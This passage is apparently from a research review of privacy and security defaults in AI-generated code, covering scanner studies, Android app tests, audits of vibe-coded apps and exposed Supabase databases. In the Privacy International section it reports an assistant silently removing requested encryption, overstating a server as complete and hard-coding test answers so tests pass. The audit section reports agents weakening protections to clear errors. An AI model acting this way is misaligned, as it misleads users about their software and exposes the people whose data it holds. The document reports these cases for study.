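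The researchers first scored the code with a simple text-pattern scanner, because many companies check their code this way. On the first two models' programs, the scanner passed 157 of 216 items, while a manual check passed 169. The scanner's results differed from an independent AI grader's on 27 items, and the scanner was stricter on 21 of those. It often made these errors on carefully written code. One configuration stored the backup retention period in a variable, with a default of 30 days and a minimum of seven, and failed because the scanner didn't look for the number there. Another included a check that rejected open network access, but the scanner flagged it as allowing open access because the check named the address range it rejected.

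The scanner also made the opposite mistake with Opus 5's database. The setting `skip_final_snapshot` decides whether Amazon skips saving a last copy when someone deletes the database. Opus 5 had the configuration compute its value in steps:

1. The user can name the environment, and the name is "dev" (for development) if the user does nothing.
2. The configuration checks whether the environment is production. With "dev", the answer is no.
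3. It sets `skip_final_snapshot` to the opposite of that answer, which is true.
4. When someone deletes the database, Amazon saves no final copy.

The scanner looked for the word "true" next to the setting. It found the name of another variable there and passed the item.

This default suits a programmer who often creates and deletes test databases and doesn't want a saved copy of each one. Pulumi's introductory example also turns the final copy off. But a clinic owner who never changed the environment's name would be storing real appointments in a database labelled "dev". She would have been safer if the model had left the setting out. Mintlify's *db instance*, which documents a community-written Terraform module for these databases, lists the setting's default as false, which means Amazon would save the final copy. Opus 5 did document the behaviour, so only a user who didn't read the documentation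 would be unaware of it.

The researchers caught this because they rechecked all of Opus 5's passed items by hand. For the two earlier models, they had mostly rechecked the failures, so those models' scores may be slightly too high. They recommend scanning the final values after Terraform has worked them out. They did not test established scanners, so their results don't show how often those make the same mistakes.

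### Terraform code and established scanners

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) asked seven models for Terraform code for 17 tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks. One version of the prompts didn't mention security and produced up to 170 configurations per model. The researchers used two established scanners, Checkov and Trivy, to check those that Terraform accepted as valid.

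None of the configurations from Claude Opus 4.5 (which the paper calls Opus 4), Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 passed Checkov. Four from Claude, five from Gemini and two from GPT-5.4 passed Trivy. Four smaller open models had one pass between them. Including an example of a secure configuration in half of the prompts made almost no difference.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because Checkov checks for many things and a single finding is enough to fail a configuration. Even when Vargas and colleagues spelled out the required settings in other prompts, the most common failures were buckets without event notifications and buckets that didn't copy their contents to a second region. A small clinic could reasonably decide not to keep a copy of its patients' photos in a second region. The Trivy results are more worrying, because the researchers counted only findings of medium severity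 or higher.

Vanta's hypothesis would predict poor results for buckets even in Terraform. In recent versions, programmers have to turn on versioning in a separate piece of code instead of in the bucket's own definition, much like the extra calls in Python. But an all-or-nothing score can't show which protections the models included, so it provides little evidence for or against the hypothesis.

### Comparisons with human-written code

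A failure rate is hard to interpret without a human baseline, so Animesh Shaw built a benchmark called GenIaC-SecBench to provide one (Shaw (2026), *Compared to What?*). He ran 12 model set-ups from six vendors on 100 tasks, which produced 1,196 configuration files, or templates. He also collected 634 human-written templates from three public collections and ran the same three scanners on both sets. For each template, he divided the number of findings by the number of resources, such as buckets, databases and permissions.

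Findings per resource depend heavily on template size. Human templates with a single resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, while those with 20 or more averaged 1.10. The models' templates for complex tasks had around 50 resources each, so without adjusting for size, Claude Opus 4.6 appears to do better than people on these tasks, with a median of 0.68 findings per resource against 1.00 for the human templates. When Shaw compared templates of similar size, every model set-up had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. The gap was widest for templates with one resource (4.9 times) and was no longer statistically significant for those with 20 or more (1.4 times). Users may well check short templates, where the gap is largest, less carefully than long ones.

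But most of the prompts were not neutral. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 asked for an insecure state, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote logins. Another 33 asked for a protection, and only 15 described just the function. A model that opens a port when asked is following instructions, so the result doesn't show what it would do by default. The first version of the paper described all the prompts as purely functional. Shaw corrected this after Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, examined the published files and found the error.

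The 15 functional prompts gave a ratio of 4.01, but Chauhan sorted the prompts by slightly different rules, counted ten as functional and got 2.50. Shaw therefore says that the benchmark cannot isolate what models do unprompted. The broader gap remained under both sets of rules. With every request for an insecure state removed, all the set-ups still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human templates.

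There are other reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap. The human templates were written for different tasks, and many are polished examples. The software that counted resources missed many of them in two of the file formats, which makes the generated templates in those formats look smaller and worse than they are. At least some of these templates seem to be in the main comparison, since it covers more templates than the other formats could supply. Including them would inflate the ratio, probably most for templates that the software counted as having one resource. Only 27% to 35% of the leading models' templates passed a basic validity check, so many could not have been deployed as written.

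Shaw suggests that the models learned permissive settings from public code, and Jha and colleagues report that generated infrastructure files often follow common public practice instead of hardened baselines. But the human templates in Shaw's three collections are public code too, so the explanation works only if the average public template is much worse than those. That is possible, but Shaw didn't measure it.

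In a smaller study, *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models, mostly from 2025, to install the web server Tomcat using Ansible, a tool that configures servers. The prompt didn't mention security. They compared the results with 119 human-written packages for the same software. On a security scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged about 0.60, compared with 0.63 for the whole set. Only one model, Perplexity's Sonar, beat that 0.63 average. None of the models used Ansible's built-in password encryption, and six didn't set permissions on the files they created.

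Konala and colleagues conclude that the models consistently did worse than people, but the difference is small and each model wrote only one package. Human-written code didn't do well either, meeting only 23% to 43% of an industry security benchmark in a separate check. The researchers also asked each model whether its code followed any quality standards. Seven cited relevant ones, but their code scored slightly lower on security (0.599) than code from the six that said no (0.618), so such an answer gives users little reason to trust the code's security.

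The gap may disappear when agents work on established projects. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) matched 2,645 Terraform pull requests (proposed code changes) involving an agent with human ones to the same project from around the same time, and looked for six signs of wasteful design. At least one appeared in 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the human ones. Both changes in a pair had problems about 3.4 times as often as chance would predict, which suggests that the project matters more than who writes the code. This fits the earlier finding that agents copy the code around them. However, some of the "human" changes may have involved AI that left no trace, which would hide a difference.

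The study did not run security scanners, so it doesn't contradict Shaw's results. One of its six signs, keeping logs for a very long time or without limit, bears directly on privacy. Agents introduced this in 0.91% of their changes and people in 0.95%. Barrak and colleagues classify long retention as potential waste, but they found some projects that gave a reason for it, such as a compliance rule that required keeping logs for one year.

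## Tests of privacy in generated apps

Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, studied whether Android apps collect more personal data than they need or keep it too long. They worked out what data minimisation means in code, measured how well popular apps follow it, and then checked new apps that they had asked AI tools to write.

### Ten ways an app can handle too much data

The team started with the source code of 1,114 open-source apps. Two of the researchers marked the points where a programmer had decided how to handle personal data, and grouped these into ten scenarios. The scenarios cover five stages: getting permission to use data, acquiring it, transmitting it, storing it and retaining it.

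They then wrote software to look for the scenarios in apps with at least 10 million downloads. It finished analysing 9,875 of the 14,237 apps they tried, and most of the failures were large apps that took too long. They also wrote 30 prompts, three for each scenario, that described only what an app should do. One was for an app that shows the weather at the user's location. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Cursor each wrote all 30 apps, including the configuration files.

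| Stage | Example of risky code | Popular apps with the problem | Instances in 120 generated apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A calendar app declares access to contacts but never uses it | 20% | 12 |
| Permission | The app asks for the user's location as soon as it opens | 8% | 19 |
| Acquisition | The app reads every field of a contact when it needs only the name | 2% | 17 |
| Transmission | A bookmarking app sends its server a web address that contains the user's email | 9% | 6 |
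| Storage: logs | The app writes a login token to its log | 7% | 15 |
| Storage: backup | The app lets Android back up its data without limits | 46% | 104 |
| Storage: keys | The app keeps an encryption key in an ordinary settings file | No rate | 9 |
| Storage: biometrics | The app stores fingerprints itself | None found | 0 |
| Storage: encryption | The app stores account details as plain text | No rate | 20 |
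| Retention | The app keeps temporary data forever | No rate | 17 |

For the rows marked "no rate", the researchers counted the popular apps that used a relevant feature, such as encryption, but not those that should have used it and didn't. They also found evidence related to data minimisation in 76% of the popular apps. That figure seems to include good practice, such as deleting old records, so it is not the share of apps with a privacy problem.

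Some of the other rates are probably a little high. The researchers checked 30 of the apps that their software had flagged for unused permissions and found seven false alarms. They found no mistakes in the backup check's sample of 30.

Liao and Xing conclude that models inherit risky habits from human programmers and amplify them. The backup problem fits this claim, since it appeared in 87% of the generated apps. But the 12 unused permissions affected at most 10% of the generated apps, half the rate in popular ones, and excess transmission was also rarer. A new app has had no time to collect leftover permissions, whereas 248 of the popular apps still declared a permission that Android had deprecated years earlier. A small generated app also probably contains fewer advertising and analytics kits, which send out data of their own. However, the researchers wrote three prompts specifically to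 bring up each scenario, which would tend to raise the generated apps' rates.

### The backup setting

Every Android app has a manifest, a file that declares its permissions and basic settings. Suppose the clinic wants a phone app that stores a patient's appointments on her phone, with the reason for each visit. An assistant might write this part of the manifest as follows:

```xml
<application android:label="Clinic">
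    ...
</application>
```

This code doesn't mention backup. Android treats a missing `allowBackup` setting as "true", so the code has the same effect as this:

```xml
<application android:label="Clinic" android:allowBackup="true">
    ...
</application>
```

If the patient has turned on backup for her phone, Android copies nearly all of the app's files to a private folder in her Google Drive, up to 25 MB. Android Developers' *Back up user data with Auto Backup*, a page in Google's official documentation, explains that this happens roughly every night, when the phone is idle and on Wi-Fi. The copy would include her appointments. To back up only the app's display settings, the assistant would have to add a line to the manifest and write a short file of rules:

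```xml
<!-- In the manifest -->
<application
    android:label="Clinic"
    android:allowBackup="true"
    android:dataExtractionRules="@xml/backup_rules">
    ...
</application>

<!-- In the file backup_rules.xml -->
<data-extraction-rules>
    <cloud-backup>
        <include domain="sharedpref" path="settings.xml"/>
    </cloud-backup>
</data-extraction-rules>
```

Once the rules name a file to include, Android leaves everything else out of the cloud backup. This version has no rules for direct transfers between phones, so Android would still copy the appointments when the patient moves her data to a new phone that way. It also lacks the second rules file, in an older format, that phones with Android 11 or earlier need.

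Among the popular apps, 4,345 left the backup setting untouched and 232 explicitly turned backup on without adding rules, which together make up the 46%. Another 1,749 had rules, which mostly excluded particular files instead of listing the few worth keeping. The remaining third or so presumably turned backup off.

How much harm unrestricted backup does is debatable. Android Developers warns in its security guidance that an attacker could get the data through an unlocked phone or a compromised Google account. However, phones with Android 9 or later and a screen lock encrypt the backup so that only the owner can read it, and backup lets a patient recover her appointments if she loses or breaks her phone.

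Google's advice on automatic backup is mixed. The Android Developers Blog (2015) introduced it as a feature that needed "zero lines of application code", and Android Developers' *Data backup overview* still generally recommends it, partly because it requires no work. But CommonsWare's *Think About android:allowBackup* (2012) reports that Google's code checker was already warning programmers in 2012 that leaving `allowBackup` at its default could have security implications. Whether to back up appointments looks like a value judgment, but there is much less reason to back up login tokens, because the patient can replace them by logging in again.

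Backup accounts for 104 of the 219 risky instances, so the totals for each tool depend heavily on whether it counts.

| Tool | Permissions | Logging | Backup | Encryption | Retention | Other | Total | Total without backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 46 | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 4 | 28 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 28 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 59 | 31 |
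| Cursor | 7 | 2 | 28 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 57 | 29 |
| All four | 31 | 15 | 104 | 20 | 17 | 32 | 219 | 115 |

Without backup, the average falls from 1.8 instances per app to just under one. Most of Gemini's advantage also disappears, and with only 30 apps per tool, the remaining differences could easily be chance. All four tools date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer models may do better. (When the researchers added their own coding guidelines to the prompts, every total fell to zero.)

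There is a reasonable case for leaving backup out, because Google chose the default and a model's failure to mention backup may not reflect a decision. Liao and Xing don't report how many of the 104 apps omitted the setting and how many contained `allowBackup="true"`. Writing that line is hardly careless, since Google recommends setting the value explicitly and uses "true" in its example.

One reason to include the setting is that the prompts asked for a complete app with its configuration files, so writing the manifest was part of the assistant's job. The user didn't write the manifest and may never open it. Her patients' appointments end up in Google Drive whether the assistant wrote the setting or inherited it.

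Under Vanta's checklist, models got no credit for encryption that Amazon applies automatically, which is the same problem in reverse. It would be inconsistent to ignore a platform's default when it helps and count it when it hurts. For the person who will run the app, it is probably most useful to score what the finished app does. Amazon's encryption then counts in the code's favour, and Android's backup counts as one of the app's defaults, although whether it is a bad one depends on the data. For comparing how carefully the tools write code, 115 is the better total. Neither total shows how many of these defaults were silent, because the researchers examined the apps and not what the tools told the user.

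The study treats omissions inconsistently. It counts an app with no backup rules as risky, but when the researchers searched the popular apps for code that deletes old data, they found it in only 5.7% and did not count the rest as risky. If they had, retention would have been by far the most common problem. They also don't explain when a missing deletion rule counted against a generated app, so the 17 retention instances could be an undercount.

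### Privacy International's four projects

The Android study tested apps written from a single description. Privacy International's *Bad Vibes* describes longer projects, in which people kept asking an assistant for changes. The campaign group had an experienced programmer build three programs with AI coding tools and a novice build a fourth.

One of the programmer's projects was a messaging client for Matrix, a protocol that lets people on different services write to each other. Its encryption went through several stages:

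1. The first version sent every message as plain text, so anyone with access to the server could read it.
2. The programmer asked for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The assistant invented its own method instead of using Matrix's, and only people with the same client could decrypt the messages.
3. The programmer asked for the Matrix standard. The assistant chose Olm, which had been out of date since 2024.
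4. As the programmer pointed out problems, the assistant removed the encryption without saying so. The client went on sending and receiving messages as before.
5. After more prompting, the assistant started to add Olm's replacement but never got it to work.

Only the first version's use of plain text was a default. Matrix permits unencrypted messages, and many large group chats use them, but they are a poor choice for private conversations. The assistant's later removal of encryption was a failure to follow instructions, because the programmer had explicitly asked for encryption by then. It resembles the fixed-password login in Deng and colleagues' study. It is also worse for the user than the original default, because someone who has asked for encryption and seen it added will write things that she wouldn't have written before.

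The programmer also built a Matrix server, which the assistant described as a "100% complete implementation". But the server kept much of its data in temporary memory and created the same cryptographic identity every time it started, so every copy would have had the same keys. When the programmer asked for tests, the assistant wrote fixed answers into the code so that the tests would pass.

The third project was a health app, where users could record their medication, blood pressure, weight and anxiety scores and share summaries with a carer. The main functions worked, and administrators could protect their accounts with a second login factor. But the app stored passwords without a salt, which is random data added to each password before hashing. Without a salt, two people with the same password have identical password entries in the database, and a thief can crack many passwords at once.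 Salting is accepted security practice, and both agents in the Amplifying test did it, so the mistake may be unusual for recent tools.

The health app also gave administrators access to "aggregated user data" by default, which Privacy International criticises because it doesn't protect users from the people running the app. How serious this is depends on what "aggregated" means, which the group doesn't explain. An average blood pressure for all users reveals very little about any of them, but a page listing everyone's anxiety scores by name would let an administrator look up her neighbour. Even then, how much access to allow is a trade-off, as it is for the clinic's administrator, but users would probably want to know that administrators have it.

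The novice built a site where people could log in and review hiking trails. Privacy International describes its projects overall as full of hidden flaws but gives no examples from this site's code. It instead criticises the assistant for giving explanations that were vague or full of jargon, and for not readily admitting a mistake even when the novice asked directly. If that is typical, a beginner can't rely on finding out an app's defaults by asking the assistant.

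Four projects are too few to show how often these mistakes happen. Nobody repeated the builds, and no human programmer built the same apps for comparison. The group doesn't name the tool or model behind each project, so it is hard to tell whether current assistants would make the same mistakes. As a campaign group, it also has a reason to emphasise failures. Still, a single case is enough to show that an assistant can remove a protection without telling the user. The Android study could not have found this, because the removal came after repeated requests for changes.

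### Consent, sharing and deletion

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of online shops, is the closest thing to a controlled test of consent. Four models generated 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as shopping carts and sign-up forms. Four designers then checked them for deceptive designs, meaning features that steer people into choices against their own interests, and found at least one in 55.8% of the parts. A third of the prompts asked the model to serve the business's interests, a third the user's, and a third favoured neither. For the prompts that favoured neither, the rate works out at about 52%.

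Many of these designs, such as a banner that exaggerates a deal, have nothing to do with privacy. But sign-up forms were among the parts most likely to be deceptive, and one collected a name and email address without explaining how the shop would use them. The models wrote only the visible page, with no server behind it, so the study can't show where the name and email address would have gone. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

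For *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), researchers had models write Chrome extensions and looked for vulnerabilities in them. The most common vulnerability exposed cookies, browsing history or bookmarks to code that shouldn't have them. In one example, a web page sends the extension a message naming a piece of stored data. The extension looks it up, writes it to a log and sends it back to the page. Because the extension runs on every site the user visits, a malicious page could request the data too.

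Sharing with advertising and analytics companies is harder to spot in an app's own code. Liao and Xing found third-party software development kits (SDKs) in popular apps that read data the app had stored and sent it to their own servers, without the app's developer writing any code to send it. An assistant that adds such an SDK for a simple visitor count could also add the sharing. The study of generated apps found six transmission problems, but it doesn't separate the apps' own transmissions from those of SDKs, so it can't show how often this happens.

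Other research tests whether models can recognise privacy violations, which is a different skill from avoiding them. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) and *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) test models on existing Android code. In *From Legal Text to Tech Specs*, Kesari, Breaux and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 30 written descriptions of app features and asked whether each needed changes to comply with California's consent rules. Under one of these rules, a person who has refused the sale of her data and later decides to allow it must ask to opt in and then separately confirm her choice. A tester could easily check a generated app for the confirmation step, but the study didn't involve building any apps.

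Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how often generated apps add analytics, which companies receive their users' data, or whether deleting an account erases that data. Researchers have measured privacy far less than security. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), for example, scanned 400 complete web apps for security problems, while the Android study covered 120 generated apps, and nearly half of its findings concerned one backup setting.

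The methods for better privacy tests already exist. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) examined trackers and data sharing in 25 published mental health apps and checked whether their privacy policies named the companies involved. Researchers could do the same with generated apps. A deletion test would be simpler. A tester would create an account in the clinic's app, upload a photo, delete the account, and then look for the photo in the file storage, the database and the backups.

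## Audits of published apps and reports of exposed data

Controlled tests show what an assistant writes, but an app's owner might fix problems before launch. Deng and colleagues therefore audited 200 vibe-coded web apps that were already online and found at least one exploitable vulnerability in 182 of them (91%).

### How the audit worked

To find apps written by AI, the researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for traces of Claude Code, which leaves a settings folder in a project, or Lovable, a platform that builds and publishes web apps from a description. They found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after they removed tutorials, projects without documentation and very small or very large ones. They then kept only the 9,041 in which AI had made the first commit (a saved change) and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of these, 8,695 were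 web apps, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew their 200 at random from the 984.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every app twice with different sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports. The team merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live app, reducing the total to 1,287. Two researchers then reviewed these by hand and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

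The most common category was broken access control, in which an app lets people see or change things they shouldn't. It made up 29% of the vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the apps. Injection, in which an app treats an attacker's input as commands, affected 54%, and failures in login or session checks affected 51.5%. One app, which belonged to a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information and had a flaw that would have let an attacker take over its server.

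The 91% figure mostly reflects serious vulnerabilities. The researchers rated 66% of all the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity and only 9% as low, and the median affected app had six. With 200 apps, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

The figure's scope is less clear. All 200 apps were open-source GitHub projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, and a company's private app may have had a professional review that these lacked. The study also has no matched group of human-built apps, which might do badly too if each went through four AI audits. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks web security and found broken access control in 3.74% of the applications in its data, but they warn against a direct comparison because OWASP's data came from different methods. The audit is good evidence that live vibe-coded apps usually have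 exploitable flaws, but it doesn't show that they have more flaws than other small apps.

The use of AI auditors could also have skewed the results, especially because Claude Code had written many of the apps it checked. Human reviewers removed false alarms but couldn't add flaws that every auditor had missed. To check for those, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the apps without seeing the results and found nothing new. Because this sample was so small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%.

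### Eight ways the vulnerabilities arose

Two of the researchers read the code, history and comments behind each vulnerability, worked out how it was introduced, and identified eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happened | Vulnerabilities | Share | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The agent left out a protection that the user hadn't mentioned | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
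| Demo-oriented design | The agent built something suitable only for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent protected one part of the app and not similar parts | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent weakened a protection to clear an error | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| User-dependent security | The agent left a necessary step to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
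| Forgotten obligations | The agent marked a task as unfinished and never returned to it | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Hallucination | The agent relied on a technical feature that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% | Not reported |
| Insecure instructions | The user asked for something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

The paper's example of a hidden security rule is an app that takes a response from an outside service and writes it straight into a web page. In simplified form, the code does this:

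```javascript
document.write(JSON.stringify(response))
```

If the response contains a script, the visitor's browser runs it. The missing step, escaping, replaces characters such as "<" with codes that the browser displays as text. Without it, an attacker can send someone a link containing a script, which the app then writes into that person's page. On the clinic's site, the script could read a logged-in patient's appointments. With ordinary data, the page looks the same with or without escaping, so the owner has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

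Hidden rules like this one are uncontroversial. Nobody building a clinic app wants strangers' scripts to run in it, and the researchers' other examples include hashing passwords and checking permissions on the server. Like the vulnerability benchmarks, the audit doesn't cover choices that depend on value judgments, such as how long to keep data.

In the example of demo-oriented design, an app had to store tokens that gave it access to a user's account at another service. A function named `securelyStoreTokens` passed each token through this one before saving it in the browser:

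```typescript
private encrypt(text) {
    return btoa(text)  // Base64, for demo
}
```

Base64 is only another way of writing the same data. The word "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=", and anyone can decode it without a key. Any script running on the page can also read what the app has saved in that part of the browser, so an attacker could combine this flaw with the missing escaping to steal the tokens. The shortcut is reasonable in a demo with invented data. The agent noted the shortcut in a comment, but the names of both functions suggest that the tokens are safe.

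Forgotten work can look like an insecure default. In one app, the login code had a note to add a password check once the database could store passwords. The app went live without the check, so anyone could log in by entering a registered email address.

With user-dependent security, by contrast, the code may work exactly as designed. In the paper's example, an app saved copies of its database as backup files inside the project folder. The agent relied on the user to list those files in `.gitignore`, which tells the version-control tool Git what to leave out. The user didn't, and published the whole project on GitHub, including people's names, email addresses and hashed passwords. Hashing the passwords was right, but it didn't protect the names and email addresses. An experienced programmer would probably have excluded the files out of habit, but a vibe coder may never have heard of `.gitignore`.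 The agent would have been safer adding the files to it automatically.

These four modes account for 954 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, or 80%. Most of the others are not really defaults. In one case of incomplete propagation, an agent added a key check to a new group of addresses but left 11 older ones open. In a case of hallucination, the code called an encryption function that doesn't exist, and its error handling hid the failure, so the app kept storing secrets without effective encryption. Another agent followed a user's written instruction to disguise a secret key by shifting each character one or two places, and then put the key in the public code.

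The share for hidden rules is probably somewhat too high. The researchers acknowledge that they could identify an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments. If a user had typed "just skip the login for now" into a chat, the missing login could easily have looked like the agent's own omission. Agents may also have known some of the "hidden" rules, because when the researchers reran some of the tasks, agents sometimes recognised a risk and left it in the code anyway.

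### Missing access rules in Lovable apps

Many Lovable apps store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. In a traditional web app, the browser requests data from the app's server, which controls what the browser receives. With Supabase, the browser can query the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key identifies the project rather than the user, and Supabase intends it to be public.

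The protection therefore has to come from the database, through row-level security. These are rules that decide which rows of a table each user may read or change. Suppose the clinic's app stores appointments this way and has no such rules:

1. A patient logs in, and her browser asks the database for the appointments with her patient number.
2. Using tools built into any browser, someone else copies that request and removes the patient number.
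3. The database receives a valid public key and a request for every appointment, and returns them all.

A few lines would prevent this:

```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;

create policy "Patients read their own appointments"
on appointments for select
using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

The database now compares the logged-in user's identity with the patient number on each row. A patient who alters a request still gets only her own appointments, and a visitor who hasn't logged in gets nothing. The app looks the same to the patient with or without this check.

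*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit, and a colleague found Lovable apps without adequate access rules. On March 20, 2025, Palmer changed a request on Linkable, a site built with Lovable, and got the email addresses of about 500 users. The two then ran a script on 1,645 projects from Lovable's own showcase and found 303 endpoints, across 170 projects (10.3%), that returned data they should have protected. Some exposed phone numbers, payment details or secret keys for other services.

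The script looked only at home pages, so it would have missed any table that an app uses only after login. It tested whether a whole table was readable, so it may also have counted a few that the owners meant to be public. The 10.3% is a rough figure for showcase projects in March 2025, and Palmer had a competitive interest in the result. But his account of the mechanism doesn't depend on that interest, and a Palantir engineer independently found the same problem in April.

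According to Palmer, Lovable denied the Linkable problem on social media and then deleted its posts. It confirmed receiving his wider report on March 24 but never answered it. A month later it released a security scan, which Palmer says checked whether a project had any row-level rules but not whether they worked. When he tested Linkable again in May, its rules restricted logged-in users, but he could get around them by removing the login token from the request. He then added a database record marked as paid without paying the site's $2 fee.

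Palmer published the vulnerability on May 29, 2025, as CVE-2025-48757, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws. It is rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but its entry in the US government's vulnerability database is marked "Disputed" (NVD, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*). Lovable's position is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-48757*, 2025).

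That position is much weaker for Lovable than for a hosting company whose customers write their own database code, where it would be reasonable. Lovable's assistant writes the code, and many customers chose Lovable because they can't write it themselves. Deng and colleagues make a similar point about agents in general, which do most of the work while users with little expertise remain responsible for security.

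The exposure involved both the model and the platform. Apps inherited a Supabase default that, at the time, automatically made new tables reachable through its public interface. Lovable's assistant often omitted the rules that would have made this safe. Linkable had rules by the time of its later problem, but they didn't cover visitors without a login. A safer platform default might have prevented the original exposure, but somebody still has to write correct rules for each app.

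### Moltbook

Missing row-level rules also caused a much larger exposure in January 2026 at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Its founder said publicly that he hadn't written any of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, a first-hand report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how researchers found the site's public Supabase key within minutes of browsing. Because the database had no row-level rules, the key gave them access to every table.

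They could read about 1.5 million tokens, each of which would have let an attacker take over an agent's account. They could also read about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained secret keys for OpenAI's services. The app had no rate limiting, so anyone could register millions of agents. That fits the Amplifying test, in which neither coding agent limited login attempts without being asked.

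Moltbook's team responded quickly but needed four rounds of fixes. The first, less than an hour and a half after the report, protected three tables, and the second protected private messages and several other tables. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts, and changed one to prove it. After the team blocked that, Wiz found another open table with 29,631 email addresses. The last fix came about three hours after the original report.

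The repairs suggest that the problem was more complicated than the single configuration setting Wiz blames for the exposure. The team had to work out who should be able to read and write data in one table after another, which an owner who had never seen the code would have had trouble doing alone. Wiz sells security products, but it published its requests and a detailed timeline, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw. The report doesn't identify the assistant that built Moltbook, so the case can't be attributed to a particular model.

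### Newer counts and Supabase's changed defaults

Two larger counts from autumn 2026 suggest that the problem is still common. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a search by the security company UpGuard. UpGuard collected about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables that anyone could read. It mostly looked at table and field names, which suggested personal data in more than half of the databases. In the few databases it examined more closely, it found the phone numbers and visit histories of more than 100,000 customers of a parking service, and 884 passwords stored as plain text. The count includes apps that weren't built with AI and doesn't separate them from those that were.

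KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports the other count, which covers only Lovable. The security company Crissy Field and the German newspaper Handelsblatt found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive covering December 2025 to September 2026, and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database rows to visitors who hadn't logged in.

That number is a poor measure of leaks, because some data is meant to be public, such as an online shop's products. A more useful figure is the 7,403 whose rows included email addresses, about a fifth of those examined. Some of the addresses were probably public contact details, but the analysis also found a forum's 80,000 user profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages. It isn't possible to tell whether exposure has declined since Palmer's scan, because he tested showcase projects with a different method.

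Supabase has changed its defaults. Antipov reports that tables created in its control panel now get row-level security automatically, but tables that an agent creates through code may not. In a broader change, Supabase (2026) announced that new projects would require explicit permission before the public interface could reach a new table, starting with a gradual rollout on May 30, 2026. It scheduled the same change for existing projects on October 30. Supabase told customers that existing tables would keep their current permissions, so the change doesn't close tables that are already open.

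For new tables, the change means that an omission that used to go unnoticed now causes a visible error. If an agent creates the clinic's appointments table and does nothing else, the app can't read it until the agent writes a line granting access. This should help, but permission to reach a table is set separately from the rules about its rows. An agent could clear the error by granting access to every visitor and still leave out the rules, much like the side effects of function fixes in the audit. The two autumn counts don't show how agents respond to the change, because most of their data probably comes from tables that predate it.

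### Apps that anyone can open

An app can also expose data because the platform publishes the whole app to everyone. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli security company RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web assets built with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. RedAccess said that some of these tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting, and that search engines had indexed many of the apps.

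Sources differ on how many of these contained sensitive data. Axios reports that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, while The Hacker News (2026) reports that about 5,000 looked corporate and just over 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Either way, the share is around 1% or less, so the 380,000 figure mostly counts ordinary public websites. RedAccess found the apps while researching employees' unauthorised use of AI tools for its customers, and reporting a large number helps it sell that work.

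The individual cases are more convincing. Axios itself confirmed several, including cases that exposed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and full customer service conversations from a cabinet supplier in Britain. RedAccess also reported a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, disputed RedAccess's conclusion, saying that users choose whether an app is public, that public apps are supposed to be accessible, and that one click changes the setting. Base44 made a similar argument and said that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Lovable and Base44 complained that RedAccess hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Masad said that Replit had only 24 hours' notice. Netlify didn't respond.

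Masad's reply doesn't contradict the claim about defaults, since a setting can be public by default and still take one click to change. Axios doesn't describe what each platform showed users when they published an app, so it is unclear how many thought only colleagues could open theirs.

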